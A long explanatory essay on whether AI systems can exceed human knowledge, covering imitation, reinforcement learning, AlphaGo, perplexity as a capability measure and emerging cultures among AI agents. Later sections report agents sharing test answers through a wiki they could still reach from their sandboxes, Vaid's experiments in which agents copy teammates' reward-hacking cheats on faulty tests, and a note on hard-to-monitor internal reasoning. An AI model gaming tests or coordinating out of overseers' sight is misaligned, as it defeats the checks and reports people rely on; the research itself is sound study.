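Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model limited to players rated 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the theory, since a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often sound even when many of them make mistakes.

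Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Reaching 2000 may require ideas that players rated 1500 don't have, in which case a vote among those players won't produce those ideas.

To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions. Moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because there are only three groups and they measured variety mainly in openings and endgames. Variety alone also isn't enough, since a model could learn nothing from the extremely varied moves of players who chose at random. Good moves have to be more common than any particular bad one. In Henrich's model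 of spear-making, too, a group gains from having many learners only if their results differ.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. This supports the idea that lowering the temperature removes errors in tasks other than chess, though it doesn't show that the models did better than the people who wrote their training text.

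### Learning from specialists

The proof about plain sampling assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. But lawyers write more about law than doctors do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without that assumption.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor wrote 90% of the medical ones, a model that copies them at a temperature of 1 will score

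0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The model beats both the doctor and the lawyer without lowering the temperature. If both people write equal shares of the answers in each field, it scores 70%, the same as they do. If the doctor writes most of the legal answers and the lawyer most of the medical ones, it scores 54%. Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two experts, plain imitation can beat both only if each expert tends to write more on the questions they answer better. Cunningham had made the same point with examples. He expected models to do badly on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate.

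Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can surpass the experts it imitates. In denoising, the experts all answer the same questions and their mistakes cancel out. In selection, the model uses the answer of the expert who knows the subject. In generalisation, it combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could.

They tested all three with a large set of made-up facts about people, places and other things. The names were fictional, so the models could not have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about the parts of this world they knew, or thought they knew.

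To test denoising, Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the writing of 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature, but did little better than the individual experts at a temperature of 1. The correct answer could be the most common one because the experts' mistakes were scattered. This is a favourable case, since real people tend to make the same mistakes, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge.

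For selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 subjects, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and the experts mostly wrote about what they knew. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about other subjects.

Generalisation was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Orla wrote a certain song, and another knows that Orla was born in Tarn. Neither can say where the song's writer was born, but someone who knew both facts could. The researchers gave a model all the single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. They then asked it two-step questions that no single expert could answer.

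| Method | Two-step questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple associations | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with the single facts phrased in several ways | 37% |
| Letting the model write out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, so its errors came from failing to combine them. Training on more two-step examples helped, but preliminary tests suggested that a larger model would make little difference. Writing out the intermediate step helped most, because the model could find the songwriter first and then her birthplace. Each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

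These results are good evidence that imitation can produce correct answers that none of the people imitated could have given alone. But two experts with a few minutes to talk could have answered the same questions. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery, and they invite others to study further ways a model could surpass its sources.

### What it would take to pass the human frontier

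Denoising alone can't take a model past the human frontier, because it favours common answers and can't supply a correct one that nobody gives. It can even be a disadvantage, since new knowledge often starts as a minority view and a low temperature removes rare correct answers along with rare mistakes. A model might avoid this if it could recognise which writers were reliable, but following them would take it only as far as the frontier. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

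Greater reliability could still take a model further when a task has many steps. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI could learn human ways of reasoning and then use them faster and with fewer errors. If an argument has 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it, someone who gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it correctly about 36% of the time. With 99.8% accuracy at each step, that rises to 90%. The first reasoner would almost never complete a 500-step argument correctly, while the second would succeed more than a third of the time. Groups of people also catch each other's mistakes, so the model would have to be more reliable than a careful team.

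An imitator could also surpass people by working faster. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of systems that learn from demonstrations, notes that surpassing the expert is usually not the aim, but that a trained imitator can handle much larger problems than the expert could in practice. A model no better than an ordinary researcher at any one step could therefore produce results that people would never have had time to reach. For long projects, this argument still faces Byrnes's objection that a model with fixed weights can't keep building on its own new ideas.

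Combining knowledge from different fields looks like the most promising way for imitation to go beyond what people already know. A million scientific papers make about 500 billion pairs, and although researchers could discuss any given pair, they can't discuss them all. A model that has read about both surgery and metallurgy, for example, might be the first to see how to make a better artificial hip. For that to happen, the answer has to follow from what people have already written, and the model has to combine the right pieces without having seen an example of that combination. Abreu and colleagues' results suggest that models can sometimes do this, though in a much simpler setting.

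A model with better priors could do more than combine known facts. It might find a law that nobody had thought of in existing records, as in the Brahe example. This requires records detailed enough to contain the pattern, and a model whose assumptions happen to fit the world better than a scientist's do. Even then, the model can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

Tacit knowledge has a different limit, in that it lets a model surpass people only in qualities they can recognise. A model can learn to write prose that people prefer to anything they could write themselves, but readers may be able to tell which of two essays is more persuasive without knowing which is true.

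It's hard to tell from the models companies now release how much these mechanisms can achieve. The models behind recent discoveries were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what imitation alone could have done. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the question of what a model could do if it only predicted human text had little practical importance, because developers were adding other kinds of training.

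Even if a model often combines knowledge correctly, people would still need a way to tell which of its answers are right. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, the best method got more than a third of the two-step questions wrong, and the researchers could identify the errors only because they had made up the facts. At the frontier of human knowledge, nobody has the answers in advance. A large set of new ideas from a model, most of them right, would be valuable, but someone would have to test them before anyone could rely on them or train the next model on them.

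## The case that trial, search and checked answers carry AI past the human record

A model that only imitates people has no way to find out which of its new ideas are right. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI systems should find out by trying things and learning from the results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitation can make a system competent at many human tasks, but doubt that it can make one superhuman at the most important ones. They think that the human data that could still improve a strong model is running out, and that it doesn't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies.

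Imitation also passes on mistakes. A model that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making predictions, seeing some fail and changing their theories. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI has to do the same.

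"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn over months or years from the effects of their own actions. Their rewards would come from measurements such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than from a person who judges an action before its outcome is known. For example, someone who rates cake recipes by reading them may reject a strange one that would taste wonderful, but someone who eats the cake can reward it.

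Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, as an early example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Both men have since started companies. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that first learned the video game StarCraft II by imitating human games and later reached the level of top professionals.

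Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes Sutton's goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with Sutton and the cofounder of his new Oak Lab, summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating what it has learned. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

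The money shows that investors are confident, but not that the approach works outside games. The best evidence so far comes from Go and from language models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement.

### How Go programs outgrew human games

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. Silver and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. Its predictions were right 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more likely. This copy beat the network trained only on human games in more than 80% of their games.

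AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before each move. The network trained to imitate human players guided this search better than the stronger network that had learned from self-play. The researchers thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that some professional commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. A model that only imitated human players, sampling at a low temperature, would almost never choose such a move, but AlphaGo chose it because its search found it likely to lead to a win.

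Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then left out the human games altogether. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, knew the rules and began by playing at random. It improved by repeating four steps:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Guided by these estimates, the program explores 1,600 continuations, which gives it a better set of move probabilities than the network's first guess.
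3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner.

The network still learns partly by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which plays better than the network does alone. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better play to imitate.

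After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. The researchers also trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. The table compares it with the earlier programs. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

| Program | First learned from human games? | Elo rating | Result |
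|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 | |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui. Search added more than 2,000 points.

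To compare learning from people with learning from self-play, the researchers trained another network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It was right about 60% of the time on games it had not seen. At first it played much better than the self-taught network, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it. The self-taught network became better at predicting which professional would win, but it never predicted professionals' moves as well, so judging the two networks by how well they imitated people would have put the weaker player first.

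Starting from human games did not keep AlphaGo Master near human level. It improved from there with the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero and ended up far above any human player. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still and beat Master 89 games to 11, but the two programs also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the human games did any harm.

Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game exactly, and self-play supplies an equally strong opponent at every stage, so the program always wins some games and loses others. A language model working on mathematics has no such opponent, so developers have to find problems of the right difficulty for it.

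### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

A language model can't start from random output as AlphaGo Zero did, because random text practically never proves a theorem. Pretraining brings the model to a point where it sometimes succeeds. One step of reinforcement learning with a verifier can then work as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with an answer that a verifier can check, such as a programming task with tests.
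2. It writes 16 attempts, which differ because it samples each token at random from its probabilities.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.
5. Training adjusts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

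The method rewards every step in a successful attempt, whether or not it helped. Over thousands of problems, though, useful steps occur more often in attempts that pass, so training gradually makes the model more likely to take them.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance falls to 0.16%. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve occasionally, and as it improves, it starts to solve harder problems occasionally and can learn from those too.

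The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 at hard mathematics and software work, but calls it extremely inefficient. One reason is that a 20,000-token attempt yields only a pass or fail, at most one bit of information, while pretraining measures the model's error at every token.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn from these few bits. It took a pretrained model and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it human examples of step-by-step reasoning. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek named the result R1-Zero, which recalls AlphaGo Zero, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had already learned from an enormous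 amount of human text.

R1-Zero's answers also became much longer during training, without any instruction to write more. It learned to check its work, find mistakes and try other methods, which amounts to a search carried out in writing. Suppose each try at a problem has a 20% chance of success, and the model can always detect a wrong answer. With up to five tries in one response, it will succeed 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the time. The benefit is smaller if the model misses some of its mistakes or makes the same one on every try.

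Software outside the model can search too. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while the best comparable method since 1969 had needed 49. The growing collection of programs stored the search's progress, so the language models did not have to learn anything new along the way. This is a small counterexample to the idea that fixed weights prevent a system from building on its own discoveries, although each improvement was a piece of code and not a new concept of the kind Steven Byrnes has in mind.

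Whatever the method, the results are only as good as the verifier that checks them. A model can pass a weak software test by writing a program that recognises the test's inputs and prints the expected outputs. A proof checker is much harder to fool if the theorem is stated correctly, and AI systems have used this kind of checking to solve famous open problems. Many other fields have no easy way to check answers.

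### Does reinforcement learning create ability or bring it out?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. To test this, they compare a pretrained model, called the base model, with the same model after reinforcement learning, and give both many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

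pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 256, this probability is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A model that fails 99% of the time on a single attempt will therefore usually succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose half the problems on a test are medium and half are hard. The base model solves medium problems 30% of the time and hard ones 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on medium problems to 90%, but the model then relies so heavily on its most common methods that it never solves a hard problem.

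| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Model after reinforcement learning solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks about three times as capable. With 256, it looks about half as capable.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that those solutions were not new to them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's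 answers extended the range of problems it could solve.

Reinforcement learning can make a good answer more common and a rare correct one disappear, as sampling at a low temperature does. Something similar happened in AlphaGo, where the network trained by self-play was the stronger player but gave the search a less varied set of moves to consider.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison in mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning. Guessing is also much less of a problem in programming. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful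 only if its reasoning was correct too. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts. However, they used another language model to check the reasoning, and it can misjudge a solution.

Another reply was that the models had not trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already fairly strong, training did not change the range of problems the model could solve, or narrowed it, as Yue and colleagues had found.

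Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills by having it combine ones it already has. They taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model became better at longer chains of operations that it had never practised. Further training on its own correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. With reinforcement learning, the model learned a general way to combine operations it already knew, which models trained by imitation had difficulty doing in Abreu and colleagues' experiment with facts about fictional people.

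The results are easier to reconcile if "already able" means able within some practical number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any solution that can be written as text. Before training, AlphaGo Zero's random network could also have played brilliantly by chance, but with about 200 legal moves per turn, its chance of finding a particular sequence of 10 moves was about 1 in 10²³. We would not normally say that it could already play Go. If reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of success from one in a trillion to one in ten, it is reasonable to call that a new ability. If the chance starts at one in a hundred, "more reliable" is a better description. Yue and colleagues' results mostly show improved reliability, while the logic puzzle results in *ProRL* look more like new abilities.

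Even a model that only becomes more reliable can pass the human frontier if it has a verifier. Suppose a base model writes a correct proof of an open problem once in 10,000 attempts. A proof checker can pick out the correct one, which nobody could otherwise find among the 9,999 failures, so the model needs only enough computing power to keep trying. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities matters more for how long progress will last. If it mainly brings out what pretraining stored, its gains will run out once the model is reliable at everything it can already sometimes do, and further progress will depend on better prediction.

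### What better prediction still adds

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the methods used to build modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), he described the training of reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought.

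He measures prediction by log-perplexity, also called loss, where lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity is 1.07.

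overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of Pachocki's figures. In the table, the last column converts each one into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
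| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These small differences compound over a long text. A fall of 0.15 per token, from GPT-4's level to 0.76, makes a typical 1,000-token passage about 10⁶⁵ times more probable.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI figures that show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, apart from the larger model GPT-4.5. Silver and Sutton's claim, made in the middle of that period, that progress from human data was slowing fits these figures well, but the improvement in 2026 doesn't fit a lasting slowdown. Some of that improvement may come indirectly from experience,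 because OpenAI's newer models learn partly from text written by earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning.

This reading rests on tests against OpenAI's own unpublished code, and Mowshowitz notes that the company has only a small amount of this held-out data. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The measure may track general progress without predicting what a model will be able to do.

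Better prediction also seems to improve a model's reasoning when it writes nothing down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to a model's architecture helped too. draganover (2026) collected further evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without written steps.

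Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. Wang and colleagues' finding suggests that this division is too simple, because prediction also teaches the network to do some reasoning internally. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument that good prediction can require more than copying the steps people write down. Internal reasoning also makes models harder to supervise, because people can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write.

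OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to use perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", when agreeing on limits to how capable their models may become (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

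Kaplan compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 predicts text hardly any better than GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, while GPT-4.5, which does predict text better than GPT-4o, scores 10 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Most of this progress would not have shown up in measures of text prediction.

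Kaplan also warns that companies can shift their loss figures by changing the training mix or the test format. If they agreed to limit pretraining alone, they would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that each company measures loss on its own code, so their scores can't be compared directly.

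Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that perplexity is not a complete measure of capability, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim that later methods harness what prediction provides. We can't tell from a capability score whether reinforcement learning brought out much more of what GPT-4o's level of pretraining had stored or taught the newer models something that pretraining had not.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast reasoning models would improve if their base models stopped getting better at predicting text. He followed the progress over time of open-weight models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text.

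If this holds for the leading companies' models, ending all progress in pretraining would cut the pace of AI progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. Some open models also learn from the output of stronger ones, so part of their improvement at fixed perplexity may depend on better pretraining of those stronger models.

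## Whether populations of AI agents build a culture of their own

AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Many AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do long tasks, can now also read what other agents have done. If one agent finds a better method, thousands of others can copy it within seconds and build on it. Such a population might accumulate knowledge much faster than people did, even if no single agent were cleverer than a good researcher.

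In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compare most AI discovery systems to science before preprints and open datasets, because each run is isolated and its results seldom reach other agents. They ask whether agents would make substantially faster progress if they built on one another's partial results.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or mediate. They analyse it as biologists analyse evolution, in terms of variation, transmission and selection. To accumulate knowledge, agents have to try different things, pass on what they find and keep the better versions. Computers are extremely good at passing things on, but it is much less clear that AI agents try enough different things or keep the better versions.

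### How many learners a million copies are worth

A computer can copy a file or a model's weights without error. In Henrich's model of skill loss, α, the amount a typical learner loses in copying, would then be zero. The critical population, below which a skill decays, would be exp(−0.577), or about 0.56, which is less than one agent. A skill that agents store as a file should therefore never decay, however few agents there are. This doesn't apply to everything they share, since an agent can still misunderstand another's notes.

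With α at zero, progress depends on the number of learners and on how much their results vary. Companies can run huge numbers of agents, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The copies bet against one another on two-choice questions, many of them about common misconceptions. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between two agents' errors, N agents are worth about

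N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.7 even a million copies are worth only about 1.4 forecasters. The experiments closely matched the formula.

| Copies in the market | Questions the market got right | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
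| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

Much of the similarity came from training on raters' preferences. In one family of open models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Mixing two model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, but ten agents were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Using models from different companies may not help much either. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the problem could get worse as models improve. Some of the similarity arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026)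 reports that this shared difficulty accounts for most of the tendency of one model's copies to fail together.

These figures describe groups that pool their answers. By the same formula, ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth only 3.6 independent forecasters, yet people have accumulated a great deal of culture. Cultural progress needs only one person to find something better, as long as the others can recognise and copy it.

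Correlation does less damage to this kind of search. Suppose the quality of agents' attempts follows a bell curve and any two copies' attempts have a correlation of 0.7. Only the part of an attempt's quality that the copies don't share can make it better than the others. On average, the best of 1,000 copies will then do about as well as the best of 16 independent learners. That is a large loss, but 16 is still far better than 1.4. The calculation assumes that agents can tell which attempt is best and that the copies don't share a blind spot that rules out the right answer.

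*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding agents brought diminishing returns and that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably improved results.

### Generations of simulated learners

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learners could accumulate skill over generations. The learners were small networks with simple tasks, such as guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order or finding a short route between cities. Each new generation could watch the best member of the previous one, but with a probability that fell steadily to zero, so the learners had to manage alone by the end.

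Several generations usually did better than one learner with the same total experience. In one version of the digit task, learners that had watched one earlier generation did better than a single learner that trained for the length of five generations. The single learner settled too early on what it first learned, while each new generation started afresh with a good example to watch.

In another version of the digit task, Cook and colleagues first trained the networks alongside an artificial teacher whose accuracy they could adjust. The networks relied on copying and explored too little when the teacher was too accurate, and they didn't learn to use others' examples when it was too random. The researchers' program made selection easy by picking the best performer for the next generation to watch.

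In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a simulated landscape with a nourishing plant, a weed that crowded it out and a less nourishing wild food. The agents could carry water and seeds and pull up plants, but nobody taught them to farm. Small groups discovered farming if wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. They watered the nourishing plant, removed the weed and moved around less.

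In larger groups, cheaters that exploited the crops without tending them made farming unstable. Farming became stable again when agents could pass the practice on to later generations, so social learning preserved a useful discovery that individual learning alone would have lost. But the agents made one big discovery in a world whose rules already allowed it, which falls short of a culture that keeps adding new ones.

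Language models can also pass on things that the recipients could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents developed new languages, and some spread to weaker models that could not construct them alone. Stronger models had invented the languages, so this doesn't show knowledge building up beyond what any agent could do. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated society of language models that extended one another's creations under some conditions and collapsed or stopped developing under others. Having more agents or more intelligent ones was not enough to keep the society developing.

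### What agents copied without instructions

Researchers designed the societies in these simulations, but in June 2026 thousands of agents formed one that nobody had planned. OpenAI was giving them a timed test in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and the agents found they could still edit a small public wiki. They used it to leave questions and answers for other agents taking the same test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so the wiki was their only way to pass anything on.

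De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test. For each edit, they reconstructed what the agent could have seen beforehand. Agents mostly chose options in proportion to how often those options appeared in what they could see. If a page made up 20% of the list of recent edits, agents chose it about 20% of the time. If 20% of recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about the same share of new ones did too. The same was true of wording, such as whether to call the fourth question "R4" or "#4".

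A simple simulation reproduced the pattern of usernames. Each newcomer built a name from three pieces. For each piece, it had a 93% chance of copying from one of the last 30 names, and otherwise it invented the piece. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 among the real agents.

The agents had a culture in the everyday sense, with conventions that outlasted every agent that followed them. But the simulation does not model quality, and copying whatever is common does not improve anything. This is harmless for usernames, but De Marzo and colleagues warn that if agents copy claims about the right answer in the same way, whoever writes first can steer the whole population. Their study covered pages, names and wording, so it doesn't show whether agents copied correct answers more often than wrong ones.

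Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments that gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
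|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them.

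The habit weakened when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

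Vaid's problems were extreme because cheating was the only way to pass, but they show a danger of accurate copying. If a faulty check accepts a cheat, the cheat can spread through the population as easily as a real improvement.

### Model collapse as a failure of copying

Training a new model on an old model's output can lose a lot, whereas copying the old model's weights loses nothing. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes model collapse as a severe decline in performance when much of a model's training data comes from other models. Generated text underrepresents rare material, so the next model learns from a narrower range of text and produces a narrower range still.

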